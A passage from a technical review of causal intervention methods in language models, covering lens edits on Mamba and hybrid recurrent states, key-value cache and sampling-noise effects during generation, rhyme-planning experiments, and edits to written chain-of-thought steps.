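$$x_{\text{exchange}} = x - 2\,\frac{(b-a)\cdot x}{\lVert b-a\rVert^2}\,(b-a).$$

The signed transfer removes the old concept's component and adds the same amount of the new one. The guarded edit ignores the sign of that component, so it always pushes from the old concept towards the new one. The exchange swaps the two coordinates. If $a$ is (1, 0) and $b$ is (0, 1), the edits have these effects:

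| Before the edit (old, new) | Signed transfer | Guarded edit | Exchange |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 1) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (1, 3) |
| (−3, 1) | (0, −2) | (−6, 4) | (1, −3) |
| (1, 3) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (3, 1) |

Only the guarded edit raises the new concept's coordinate when the old concept's coordinate is negative. The exchange lowers the new concept's coordinate if it is already larger than the old concept's.

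None of these is an interchange intervention. Suppose a model identifies a physicist and then looks up his first name, and we want to replace Einstein with Newton. An interchange intervention would insert the value that the model computed in a source run about Newton. The lens edit instead inserts a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to output "Newton", and the base run's state determines how much of it is inserted. Because the lens selects directions for their effect on the output, a switch to "Newton" is by itself only weak evidence that the model stores the physicist's identity there. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the transformer Minerva-7B, also concludes that the lens is more useful for reading than for causal intervention.

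The amount is uncertain too. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, compared the final states of a 130-million-parameter Mamba on unrelated sentences, after averaging the entries of each channel. The mean cosine similarity was 0.9999, an angle of less than one degree. If the states in Wang and Reid's models are this similar, the product $x \cdot a$ mostly measures what all prompts have in common rather than whether the old concept is present.

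A swap found with DAS avoids this problem because whatever the source and base vectors share cancels out. Small differences between nearly parallel states can still carry information. In the same study, a classifier trained on these final states learned nothing about grammatical acceptability, but another judged sentiment from them with 79.0 percent accuracy, compared with 84.4 percent from averaged token outputs.

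Repeating the edit makes the amount of change even harder to control. Wang and Reid edited every token of the prompt throughout the middle half of the network, and each edited state carried over to the next token. If a layer kept its state perfectly and wrote nothing new, the exchange would turn (3, 1) into (1, 3) at one token and back into (3, 1) at the next. The guarded edit would turn (−3, 1) into (−6, 4), then (−12, 10), then (−24, 22). In a real layer, decay, new input and overlap between $a$ and $b$ would all weaken these effects, but an exchange could still partly cancel itself, and a guarded edit could still push the state far outside its natural range.

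### Naming a concept and using it

To test naming, Wang and Reid gave the models prompts that ended with a request such as "Name a country". If the model was about to answer "Canada", they replaced Canada with another country that was not among its ten likeliest answers, such as Brazil. The edit succeeded if "Brazil" entered the top five predictions for the next token:

| Model | Trials | Exchange, state | Exchange, both | Guarded, state | Guarded, residual | Guarded, both |
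| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mamba-1 | 446 | 31 | 85 | 290 | 417 | 426 |
| Mamba-2 | 335 | 1 | 114 | 258 | 291 | 333 |
| Mamba-3 | 728 | 7 | 207 | 662 | 713 | 677 |
| Nemotron (hybrid) | 621 | 0 | 130 | 489 | 605 | 621 |

On Mamba-2, the guarded edit to both the recurrent state and the residual stream raised the count from 114 to 333 out of 335. Editing the state alone was also enough in most trials, so the state can influence which word comes next.

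When only the state was edited, random directions of matching size never succeeded on Mamba-1 or Mamba-2, and succeeded in at most 10 trials on Mamba-3 and 17 on Nemotron. Reversing the guarded edit on Mamba-2's state never succeeded either. But each control matched the size of the edit it accompanied, and the guarded edit and the exchange differ in size. When Wang and Reid limited the guarded edit to a small fixed size at each location, it succeeded in 49 of 335 trials instead of 258. It still improved the new word's rank in 332 trials, so the direction matters, but the high success counts also depend on the edit's size.

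The two-hop questions required the models to use the edited concept. Replacing an elephant with a snake in a question about an animal's nose, for example, should have changed the answer to "tongue", and "snake" counted as a failure. These are the results of the guarded edit on 90 questions per model:

| Model | Answers: residual | Answers: state | Answers: both | Concept named: residual | Concept named: state | Concept named: both |
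| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mamba-1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 53 | 0 | 55 |
| Mamba-2 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 33 | 10 | 37 |
| Mamba-3 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 63 | 14 | 74 |
| Nemotron (hybrid) | 16 | 5 | 1 | 49 | 31 | 73 |

"Answers" counts the requested answers, and "concept named" counts the trials in which the model output the new concept itself. The joint edit that made Mamba-2 name the new concept almost every time produced only 6 requested answers here, and the model output the concept 37 times. Each of the three Mamba models gave one "requested" answer without any edit, so the edit sometimes made no difference.

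Mamba-3 shows the sharpest contrast between the state edit and the joint edit. The state edit produced the requested answer on 16 of 90 questions, but the model gave one of those answers without any edit. Each of three random edits to the state also produced one requested answer, so the guarded edit accounts for about 15 successes. With only 90 questions, the true rate for the state edit could plausibly be from 11 to 27 percent, while the rate for the joint edit is probably below about 4 percent. In the elephant example, Mamba-3 answered "tongue" after the state edit and "snake" after the joint edit. The same change from the answer to the concept occurred in 11 of the 16 successful trials.

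Edits to the recurrent state and the residual stream do not always interfere with each other. With the signed transfer, Mamba-3 gave 12 requested answers after a state edit, 3 after a residual edit and 14 after both. The drop to zero requested answers after both edits therefore depends on the guarded formula. The guarded residual edit gave no requested answers by itself, so adding it to the state edit may have overridden a successful intervention.

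The Mamba models' low accuracy also limits what these tests can detect. Before any edit, Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 answered only 20, 25 and 27 of the 90 original questions correctly, and Wang and Reid did not check whether the models knew the answers for the new concepts. Wang and Reid report in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) that a larger transformer, Qwen3.6-27B, gave the requested answer 47 times with the signed transfer. Qwen also differs from the Mamba models in size and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a recurrent state.

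### Explanations that remain open

Why would a model name the new concept when the question calls for something derived from it? Wang and Reid leave four explanations open:

- The model may compute the right answer internally, but the edit raises the score of the concept's own name even more.
- The prompt still describes the old concept, and unedited parts of the network may bring it back.
- The edit may damage the representation of the question, so that the model knows *who* but no longer knows *what about him*.
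- Repeated edits may add up to an unnaturally large change, as in the example of the guarded edit.

The saved results cannot separate these, because Wang and Reid recorded the probability of the requested answer but not of the new concept, and did not save complete continuations.

An interchange experiment could narrow them down. Its high-level model would have two steps, in which the clue determines the person, and the person and the question together determine the answer. Take these two prompts:

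| Run | Prompt | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | Think of the physicist who discovered relativity. His first name is | Albert |
| Source | Think of the physicist who discovered gravity. His first name is | Isaac |

The experimenter would choose clues with the same number of tokens and keep only pairs that the model answers correctly. The swap takes place once, after the full stop, which allows for the one-token delay found in Mamba and ends before the question begins. The three conditions are:

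- State only: in a middle band of layers, copy the recurrent states and convolution buffers from the source run after the full stop.
- Residual only: at the clue and the full stop, copy the residual stream leaving the top of that band. This changes what the higher layers store and leaves the band's own states alone.
- Both: make both replacements.

Because the prompts are identical up to the clue, the joint swap gives the band and all higher layers exactly the stores they have in the source run. Only the lower layers keep values from the base. (Swapping those as well would replace a full separating set and merely reproduce the source run's answer.) The possible outcomes have different interpretations:

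| State only | Residual only | Both | Likely interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isaac | Albert | Isaac | The band's states carry the person |
| Albert | Isaac | Isaac | The higher layers' states carry the person |
| Albert | Albert | Isaac | The band and the higher layers each hold enough to preserve the old answer |
| Isaac | Albert | Albert | The two changes interfere even with natural values |
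| Albert | Albert | Albert | The lower layers still supply the old person |

If these swaps produced "Isaac" where lens edits had produced "Newton", the problem would be in the lens edits. To find out why they failed, the experimenter could apply a lens edit once, after the full stop, at the size of the natural difference between the two runs. If the model then produced "Isaac", that would suggest the earlier edits failed because of their repetition, their size or damage to the question. If it still produced "Newton", the direction of the edit would be the likely problem. Recording the probabilities of all three names would show whether "Isaac" had become more likely without becoming the top answer.

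The same swap should work with a different question. If the prompt continues "His country of birth is", the answer should change from Germany to England. Transferring the representation of Newton would produce both "Isaac" and "England", whereas making one word more likely could not easily do so. As a control, a source prompt that describes Einstein in another way should leave both answers unchanged.

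If a model answers 30 percent of questions correctly, as Mamba-3 did, and the two answers in a pair are independent, only 9 percent of pairs will have two correct answers and be usable. The experiment would then need about 2,200 candidate pairs to find 200 usable ones, or fewer if the experimenter starts with facts the model is likely to know.

### Why hybrids need the key-value cache

With the signed transfer, editing Nemotron's residual stream produced 31 of the 90 requested answers, editing its recurrent states produced none, and editing both produced 31 again. The recurrent states may still play a part in such questions, because Wang and Reid did not edit the key-value cache directly, and attention can retrieve the old concept from keys and values that a state edit leaves largely unchanged. The counts are also not a fair comparison, because the edits covered 27 layers of the residual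 stream but the states of only 12.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested the key-value cache and the recurrent state separately in the hybrids Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1. They let each model read a context, then kept only one of the two before it answered. With the cache alone, exact retrieval kept 64 to 98 percent of its accuracy, while with the recurrent state alone it fell to zero. The models answered in the right language 70 to 80 percent of the time with the recurrent state alone, but only 1 percent of the time with the cache alone.

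The team then combined the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. The answer took its content from the cache's context and its language from the state's context. If the cache came from an English text with the code 4812 and the state from a French text with the code 7350, the expected answer would be 4812, in French. The cache and the state both come from real runs, so this method is much closer to an interchange intervention than a lens edit is. Because it swaps the entire cache or state, it shows what kind of information each carries but doesn't locate a variable within either.

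Swapping only the recurrent state in such a hybrid would probably fail to change a retrieved fact, even if done correctly. In a hybrid, the physicist experiment would therefore need another condition that copies the attention layers' keys and values at the clue and the full stop, both alone and together with the recurrent states. The short convolution's stored inputs matter too. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) describes a recurrent layer that stores one matrix per head plus the layer's last three inputs. The paper's method copies both when transferring a prompt between models.

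An experimenter can still replace the keys and values at the clue after the prompt has ended, but replacing the recurrent state at the clue requires saving it during the run and restarting from there.

Some hybrids use Gated DeltaNet layers in place of Mamba-2, which also changes how long an edit lasts. *LinearKV* (2026) gives their update as

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\,S_{t-1} + u_t,$$

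where $k_t$ is the current token's key, $u_t$ is the new content, and $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ control how much the layer keeps and erases. If $k_t$ has length 1 and $\beta_t$ is 1, the layer completely erases an edit stored under that key but keeps a fraction $\alpha_t$ of an edit stored at right angles to it. One retention factor per token is therefore not enough to track an edit, as it is in a Mamba-2 head, and the experimenter has to multiply the whole matrices.

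## Interventions that span many generated tokens

A swap made during one forward pass of a transformer can affect later passes through the keys and values it changes in the key-value cache and through the tokens the model then generates.

Suppose an experimenter replaces the residual stream at one token after layer 20 of a 40-layer model. The token's cached keys and values stay the same in layers 1 to 20 but change in layers 21 to 40, and every later pass can read the changed entries. If the token is in the middle of the prompt, the tokens after it also read these entries, so some of their own entries change too. A swap after the last layer leaves the cache untouched and can affect later text only by changing the next token. If the model writes "a" instead of "an", every later pass reads "a", even if the experimenter restores the original cache.

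### Hooks and rebuilt caches

Experimenters usually make a swap with a hook, a small function that the program calls each time the network computes a chosen value. During text generation the network computes that value on every pass, so the hook runs on every pass until it is removed. If it always edits the latest token, a swap meant for one step also applies to every later step.

The effect of a hook also depends on whether the program uses a cache. With a cache, the first pass processes the whole prompt and each later pass processes only the newest token, whereas without one, every pass processes all the text so far.

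| Cache? | When and where the hook fires | Resulting intervention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | First pass only, at one prompt token | Single-step swap |
| Yes | Every pass, at the latest token | Held swap |
| No | First pass only, at one prompt token | The next pass erases the swap, and only the token already written can carry its effect |
| No | Every pass, at the same prompt token | Single-step swap |
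| No | Every pass, at the latest token | Each edit affects one prediction, then disappears |

Removing the hook after the first pass is right only if the program keeps a key-value cache. Some programs discard the cache to save memory and later rebuild it from the text, which would erase the swap mid-run. To check for this, the experimenter can record the keys and values at the swapped token just after the swap and compare them with those at the end of the run.

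### Separating the cache from the tokens

The cache and the latest token together form a separating set, so a swap has no other route to later passes. Four runs are enough to measure both routes. Take a model that answers one question with "It is an elephant" and another with "It is a whale". The experimenter swaps the state at the question mark from the whale run into the elephant run, then records the probability of "whale" right after the article. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

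| Cache | Article | Probability of "whale" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | "an", as in the base run | 0.00 |
| Swapped | "an", forced | 0.05 |
| Base | "a", forced | 0.05 |
| Swapped | "a", from free-running generation | 0.90 |

Let $Y_{ct}$ be the probability in each run, where $c$ is 1 if the cache carries the swap and $t$ is 1 if the text comes from the altered run. The total effect then has three parts:

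$$Y_{11}-Y_{00} = \underbrace{(Y_{10}-Y_{00})}_{\text{cache alone}} + \underbrace{(Y_{01}-Y_{00})}_{\text{tokens alone}} + \underbrace{(Y_{11}-Y_{10}-Y_{01}+Y_{00})}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

Here the interaction is 0.80 and the other two parts are 0.05 each. The interaction is large because "whale" is likely only when the cache holds the new answer and the text contains an article that fits it. Although the cache's own part is only 0.05, swapping the cache once the text contains "a" raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.90.

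The interaction can also be negative. Suppose a swap makes a story rainy, and the model then mentions an umbrella. If either the altered cache or a mention of dark clouds in the text alone gives "umbrella" a probability of 0.9, the separate effects add up to 1.8, twice the total effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem for parts of a network that act like logic gates. Restoring one input of an AND gate does nothing, while restoring either input of an OR gate has the full effect.

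The run with the base cache and the altered text is the ordinary model processing that text, so it needs no hook. The run with the swapped cache and a fixed text takes a single pass over the prompt and the text. The main difficulty is that the swapped model might rarely generate the fixed text on its own, in which case its later predictions reflect the mismatch as well as the swap.

### Fixing the random draws

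If the program samples its tokens, two unedited runs already differ, so a new ending after a swap may be due to the swap or to chance. The experimenter can still compare probabilities, but what the model would have written in a particular run is undefined until someone specifies how the program turns random numbers into tokens. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) explains that better data would not help, because two samplers can produce every text with the same probability, under every intervention, and still imply different answers about what would have happened in that run.

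Their solution, which Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, also use, is the Gumbel-max construction. At each step $t$, it draws a separate random number $u_t(v)$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest total:

$$x_t = \arg\max_v \big[\log p_t(v) + u_t(v)\big].$$

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. With this noise, the program selects each token with exactly the probability that the model gives it. Once the noise is fixed, the text depends only on the prompt and the network, and the base run and the swapped run can use the same noise.

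Take three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and noise of 0.1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.2 for C. The totals are:

| Probabilities of A, B, C | A | B | C | Selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −0.59 | −0.30 | −1.41 | B |
| 0.52, 0.29, 0.19 | −0.55 | −0.34 | −1.46 | B |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.26 | −0.71 | −2.10 | A |

A swap that changes the probabilities only slightly, as in the second row, leaves the selection at B. A fresh draw from the same probabilities would differ from B 71 percent of the time, even though the swap had almost no effect. The larger change in the third row switches the selection to A.

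Other noise values could also have selected B in the original run. The share of them that would still select B after the probabilities change from $p$ to $p'$ is

$$\frac{1}{p_B}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\sum_{v\neq B}\max\big(p_v/p_B,\; p'_v/p'_B\big)}.$$

This comes to 96 percent for the small change and 65 percent for the large one. The construction tends to keep the original token, a property called counterfactual stability. The selection can move from B to another token only if that token becomes more likely relative to B. In both altered rows, A becomes more likely relative to B but C does not, so noise that first selected B cannot now select C.

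The same property makes a swap look weaker. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always raises the probability of the token the model originally wrote. In the second row, it raises the probability of B from 29 to 96 percent. So when a text barely changes after a swap, the choice of sampler is part of the reason.

#### Where the noise comes from

An experimenter who generates the base run can record its noise. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every step, which takes far less memory than storing a number for each token in the vocabulary. Restarting from the original seed is not enough when a run resumes partway through a text, because the run would reuse the first draws at the wrong steps.

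When the noise used to generate a text wasn't recorded, Ravfogel and colleagues sample noise that could have produced that text. At each step, they draw a total (the model's score plus noise) for the token that appears in the text, then draw lower totals for all other tokens. They subtract the model's scores from these totals to get the noise. Many noise values fit the same text, so the method gives a range of possible alternative texts.

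#### Assumptions and rival samplers

The case for Gumbel noise rests on a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. In this model, each option has a fixed score plus independent noise drawn from the same distribution. If there are more than two options and the probabilities come from a softmax, as in a language model, that distribution has to be Gumbel. Ravfogel and colleagues adopt this model because it is simple and well established, not because they have evidence that language models must work this way. An experimenter can avoid the issue by building a sampler that adds independent Gumbel noise to each score, as Chatzi and colleagues do.

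The main alternative is inverse transform sampling. It lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and selects the token at a random point. The result after a swap can depend on the arbitrary order of the tokens. Suppose the random point is 0.705 and the swap changes the probabilities of tokens A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. In the order A, B, C, the point falls on B both before and after the swap. In the order A, C, B, it falls on B before the swap and C after it, even though C has become less likely, both in absolute terms and relative to B.

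Counterfactual stability rules out such switches, but the Gumbel method is not the only sampler with this property. Many programs sample only from the most likely tokens, and the Gumbel method then no longer guarantees stability. Chatzi and colleagues also cite an objection from Haugh and Singal, who argue that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application.

In practice, shared noise keeps texts closer together. Chatzi and colleagues took answers to 2,000 questions from two language models and replaced one token in each answer, once in the first half and once in the second. The rest of the answer stayed closer to the original with the same noise than with new noise. On one of the models they also tried inverse transform sampling, which had a similar but weaker effect.

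Small differences still accumulate as generation continues. In one story, Chatzi and colleagues changed a sea captain's name from Lyra to Maeve and reused the same sampling noise. The next sentence was identical, but the ending changed from regret to the return of the captain's lost love.

Chatzi and colleagues also combined shared noise with forced text. They had Llama 3 8B invent census records that list a person's sex early and income late, then changed the sex. In one condition they kept the text between the two fixed, and in the other the model regenerated it with the original noise. When men were changed to women, most of their incomes stayed the same or fell in both conditions, but the changes varied more when the model could also rewrite details such as occupation. This experiment changes a token rather than a hidden state, but it separates the direct effect from the effect through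 later text in the same way as the four runs.

Shared noise is necessary only for questions about individual texts. To find out whether a swap changes how often a model uses a particular rhyme, an experimenter can draw many samples with and without the swap and compare the rates. Studies of planning mostly do this.

### Does a model choose its rhyme in advance?

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to read later tokens from a single hidden state. Using linear approximations and causal interventions on GPT-J-6B, it predicted the model's later tokens with more than 48 percent accuracy at some layers. This does not require a plan, since the first word of a fixed phrase is often enough to predict the rest. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui found that on general text, linear classifiers became steadily less accurate as they predicted tokens further ahead.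 At eight tokens ahead, the classifiers did no better than guesses based on word frequency.

Rhyming couplets are a better test, because the end of the first line restricts a word that comes many tokens later. A model could choose a rhyme before it starts the second line and write towards it, or choose one only at the end. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active at the newline before the second line. In a test on 25 poems, injecting a feature for another planned word made the line end in that word 70 percent of the time.

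#### Swaps at the rhyme word and at the newline

Ma and Rui tested open models with interchange interventions. In one pair of prompts, the first line ends in "fright" in the base run and "fear" in the source run. Ma and Rui copied the hidden state at a single token from the source run into the base run and counted how often the second line rhymed with the source's word. After they copied the state from the "fear" run, one model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear".

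The choice of token determines what the result means. A swap at the rhyme word changes the clue itself, so it should work even on a model that looks for a rhyme at the last moment. A swap at the newline can work only if the model has copied information about the rhyme there and uses it later. When Ma and Rui swapped all layers at once, the largest models gave these results:

| Model | Swap at the rhyme word | Swap at the newline |
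| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma-3 27B, single-layer swaps show that the rhyme information moves from the rhyme word to the newline around layer 30. Swaps at the rhyme word stop working there, and swaps at the newline start to work, with a peak of 63 percent at layer 33. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 do most of the copying. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads carried from the rhyme word to the newline, 57 percent of lines used the new rhyme. Changing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

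In the largest Qwen and Llama models, classifiers could also predict the coming rhyme from the newline, but swapping the activations at the newline had almost no effect. Classifiers alone would not have revealed this difference from Gemma-3 27B. The Qwen and Llama models apparently store the information at the newline without using it, and go back to the rhyme word instead, much as the small counting transformers went back over the whole sequence. The results for each model come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each, so the 63 percent is imprecise (the plausible range is 48 to 78 percent), but this casts little doubt on the contrast between Gemma-3 27B and the other models.

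#### An edit that changes only the next word

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He first steered them as Lindsey and colleagues had, using features from cross-layer transcoders, which are separately trained networks that break activations down into more interpretable parts. The models read three lines of a poem and wrote the fourth, and he injected a rhyme word at the newline between the third and fourth lines.

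On Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but few of the lines ended in a word that rhymed with it. In one sample, the injected word was "around" and the model wrote "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymed with "about", as the poem required. The edit changed the token produced in the same pass, but its effect did not last until the end of the line.

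The result depends on the scoring rule. Under the rule that Jacopin fixed in advance, the number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38 of 720. But this rule also counts lines that begin and end with "around". Without lines that end in the injected word itself, the rise is only from 17 to 23. Under a rule that excludes every line containing the injected word, the count falls from 20 to 0. Jacopin concludes that steering removes such rhymes that the model produces by itself. But at most 17 of the steered lines lack the injected word, so any of them was unlikely to count under this rule.

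The features might have been the wrong ones, so Jacopin also swapped the newline's complete state at every layer in Gemma 2 2B. The source poem was identical except for the last word of its third line, which set a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with the swap and 4 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model kept to the poem's own rhyme in only about 30 percent of lines, so even a perfect swap could not have changed all 1,260. Jacopin calculated that the test would have detected a rate of 1.4 percent.

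With the swap, the fourth line began with the last word of the source's third line 33 times, compared with 4 times without it. The newline carries information about the previous word, but this small model does not use it for the rhyme. Ma and Rui found the same for Gemma-3 models with up to 12 billion parameters, so the result may reflect the size of the model more than the method.

#### Changes in the middle of the line

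In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that models with about 1 billion parameters or more plan. They steered 23 models from one rhyme family to another, such as from "-ing" words to "-ight" words, by adding, at only one token, 1.5 times the difference between the two families' average activations.

Steering at the rhyme word worked in all the models, while steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3 27B. These results mostly agree with Ma and Rui's, but the two groups define planning differently. Ma and Rui require the newline itself to influence the rhyme. Maar and colleagues also count a model that keeps the information at the rhyme word, as long as it chooses the words before the rhyme to suit it.

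Maar and colleagues' evidence comes from the words before the rhyme. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model complete the rest. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones. This is close to a test of the token route, because only the remaining words of the second line can indicate the rhyme.

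In the same study, Maar and colleagues tested the cache route, though they did not use that term. For four couplets, they steered Gemma 2 9B at the newline, kept the beginning of the second line fixed, and compared the scores of two possible continuations. Steering moved the score difference by 6 to 18 points in favour of the new rhyme. Since the text was the same, the change must have come through the stored keys and values. Giving just two attention heads their activations from the steered run reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the effect. These heads attend to the rhyme word and the newline at every token of the second line, but they influence the prediction mainly near the end of the line.

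Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in question answering. When they steered the model from a noun such as "eye" to one such as "heart", the answer changed, and the model wrote "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun. The altered state can thus affect the answer both directly and through the article in real models, as in the invented whale example.

None of the three studies reports all four runs for the same couplets. Together, the runs would show how much of a changed rhyme comes from the stored state and how much from the words leading up to it.

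### Matching variables after the texts diverge

Once a swap changes one word, token 12 of the altered run may no longer correspond to token 12 of the base run. In the "wing" couplet, the steered and unsteered lines both end five words after "above", but a longer ending would have moved the rhyme to another position. The high-level model therefore has to tie its variables to events in the text, such as "the last word of the second line" or "the first article after the question". This can be necessary even in the prompt, because Qwen and Llama treat a comma and the newline after it as one token, while Gemma uses two. The rhyme word is therefore one token before the newline position in Qwen and Llama, and two before it in Gemma.

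Held interventions also become difficult. They impose the source run's value at every later step, which requires a matching step in the source run, and there may be none after the texts diverge. One solution is to force the same continuation in both runs, so that their tokens correspond and only the prompts differ. However, at least one run then processes text that it would not have generated. Another solution is to record the source's value at an event, such as the end of a line, and insert it at the same event in the base run. But the value may also carry information about its position, as in the earlier examples of swaps between different steps.

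Shared noise has the same weakness. The Gumbel method assigns each random draw to a step, so if one run has an extra word early in the line, all later draws shift to different places in the sentence. Restarting the sequence of draws at each new line would at least realign the two runs there.

Scoring also has to be based on the event that the high-level model describes. If that model specifies only that the line should rhyme with "fear", then "appear" and "near" are equally correct, and requiring one particular continuation would count most successes as failures. The planning studies accept any word from the right rhyme family. This requires a list of rhymes, and the pronouncing dictionary that Ma and Rui used omits some valid ones. A broader criterion also produces more accidental successes, so the success rate with the swap needs to be compared with the rate without it.

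Some runs never reach the event because the model stops early or does not write a second line. Suppose 60 of 100 altered runs finish the line and 45 of those have the predicted rhyme. The success rate is then 45 percent of all runs but 75 percent of completed lines. The higher figure is misleading if the swap caused the missing lines, so experimenters should report how many runs reached the event along with the score.

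## Intervening on written and latent reasoning steps

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. These written steps should carry the computation itself, whereas the words between the swap and the rhyme in a couplet may carry part of the swap's effect. Because the steps show intermediate results in the text, an experimenter can treat each result as a variable of a high-level model and change it without searching for the right layer or direction.

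Take a problem about pens. A box holds 12 pens, and Anna buys 4 boxes, gives away 9 pens and shares the rest equally among 3 friends. A model writes 12 × 4 = 48, then 48 − 9 = 39, then 39 ÷ 3 = 13. The experimenter changes 48 to 54, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. The later lines then depend on where the model gets its numbers:

| Line | Unedited | Follows the text | Recomputes from the question | Follows the text, then answers from the question |
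| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pens bought | 48 | 54 (edited) | 54 (edited) | 54 (edited) |
| Pens left | 39 | 45 | 39 | 45 |
| Pens per friend | 13 | 15 | 13 | 13 |

The last two columns end in the same answer, so only the middle line distinguishes them. A model might also write "Wait, 12 × 4 is 48" and continue correctly, in which case it would have read the edited number but not used it as the variable's value.

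A second edit can test the link between two lines by leaving 54 in the first line but forcing the second to end in 39. A model that works only from the latest line then answers 13, while one that goes back to the first line answers 15.

Changing a number in a written reasoning step to 54 counts as an interchange intervention if the 54 comes from a source problem, such as one with 3 boxes of 18 pens. The written 54 is the same whichever problem it comes from, so the choice of source matters only if the experimenter swaps hidden states, which can carry more information than the number.

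### Editing, resampling and swapping

An experimenter can intervene on the line "12 × 4 = 48" in three ways, and each tests a different claim:

| Intervention | What changes | Claim it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edit the text | The line now reads 54 | Later lines depend on the number written here |
| Resample the sentence | The model writes a new sentence here and a new continuation | The outcome depends on which sentence the model happened to write |
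| Swap hidden states | The line still reads 48, but some layers hold values from a run with 54 | Later lines read the number from those layers |

An edit can set any value, but it may produce a line the model would never write. Resampling avoids that problem but gives up control over the value. If the model writes 48 in 999 samples out of 1,000, resampling reveals almost nothing about what the model would do with 54.

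A hidden-state swap can show where the model stores the number if it covers only some layers or directions. Copying everything the model computed at 54 before it processed later tokens would give the same result as running the model on the edited text.

### Written numbers as program variables

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, edited numbers in the reasoning of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model that they had trained to write out long multiplication digit by digit. The model was almost always right when it wrote out the steps, but when trained to answer directly it had difficulty multiplying even two three-digit numbers. Removing words such as "digit" and "carry" from the training texts made little difference, so the model seems to rely mostly on the numbers.

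The team intervened on 9,999 problems, each multiplying two four-digit numbers. In each problem, they replaced one written number with a random one of the same length, deleted the text after it and had the model finish. In one example, the model multiplies 8493 by 7. It starts with 3 × 7 = 21, writes 1 and carries 2. With the carry changed to 4, the next step gives 9 × 7 + 4 = 67 instead of 65, so the product should be 59471 instead of 59451, and the model did write 59471.

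The output matched a simulation of the altered calculation in 7,383 trials, or 74 percent. In about half of the 2,616 failures, the model took a shortcut. In one of these, the team changed a carry from 0 to 9 in the multiplication of 7967 by 1000. The edited carry changed the next digit but not the product, apparently because the model simply copies a number that it multiplies by 1. In another 767 failures, the model added up the partial products incorrectly, which does not show that it ignored the edit.

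Zhu and colleagues trained the model on texts in which every number followed from the lines before it, so training rewarded the behaviour they tested. Their result shows that a model can learn to use written numbers as variables, but a general-purpose model might rely more on the question. Some of the edits also changed the stated final result, and in those cases the model could succeed just by copying the number.

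In the same study's second task, the model finds the largest sum along a path that moves only right or down through a grid of numbers. It fills in a table in which each entry is the corresponding grid number plus the larger of the entries above it and to its left. Edits succeeded more often here than in multiplication, but the final answer can be a weak test of whether the model used an edit. In one of the paper's example grids, changing the table's second entry from 20 to 29 alters several later entries but leaves the answer at 498, because the best path doesn't pass through that cell. A model that ignored the edit would also answer 498, and only a score that covers the whole table could detect this.

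### Which sentences change the outcome

Reasoning models are trained to write long chains of thought, which are far less regular than a multiplication table. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore asked which sentences matter before asking what they contain. They chose ten mathematics problems that DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

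One way to score a sentence's importance is to interrupt the model just before and just after it, force an answer each time and compare the answers. Calculations scored highest on this measure. But a calculation may follow almost inevitably from an earlier plan, and forcing an answer right after the plan misses the plan's influence, because the model has not yet done the calculation.

Bogdan and colleagues instead let the model finish. For each sentence $S_i$, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that began with a freshly sampled sentence $T_i$ in its place. Among the latter, they counted only those in which $T_i$ differed in meaning from $S_i$, as judged by a model that turns sentences into vectors. The importance of the sentence is

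$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big],$$

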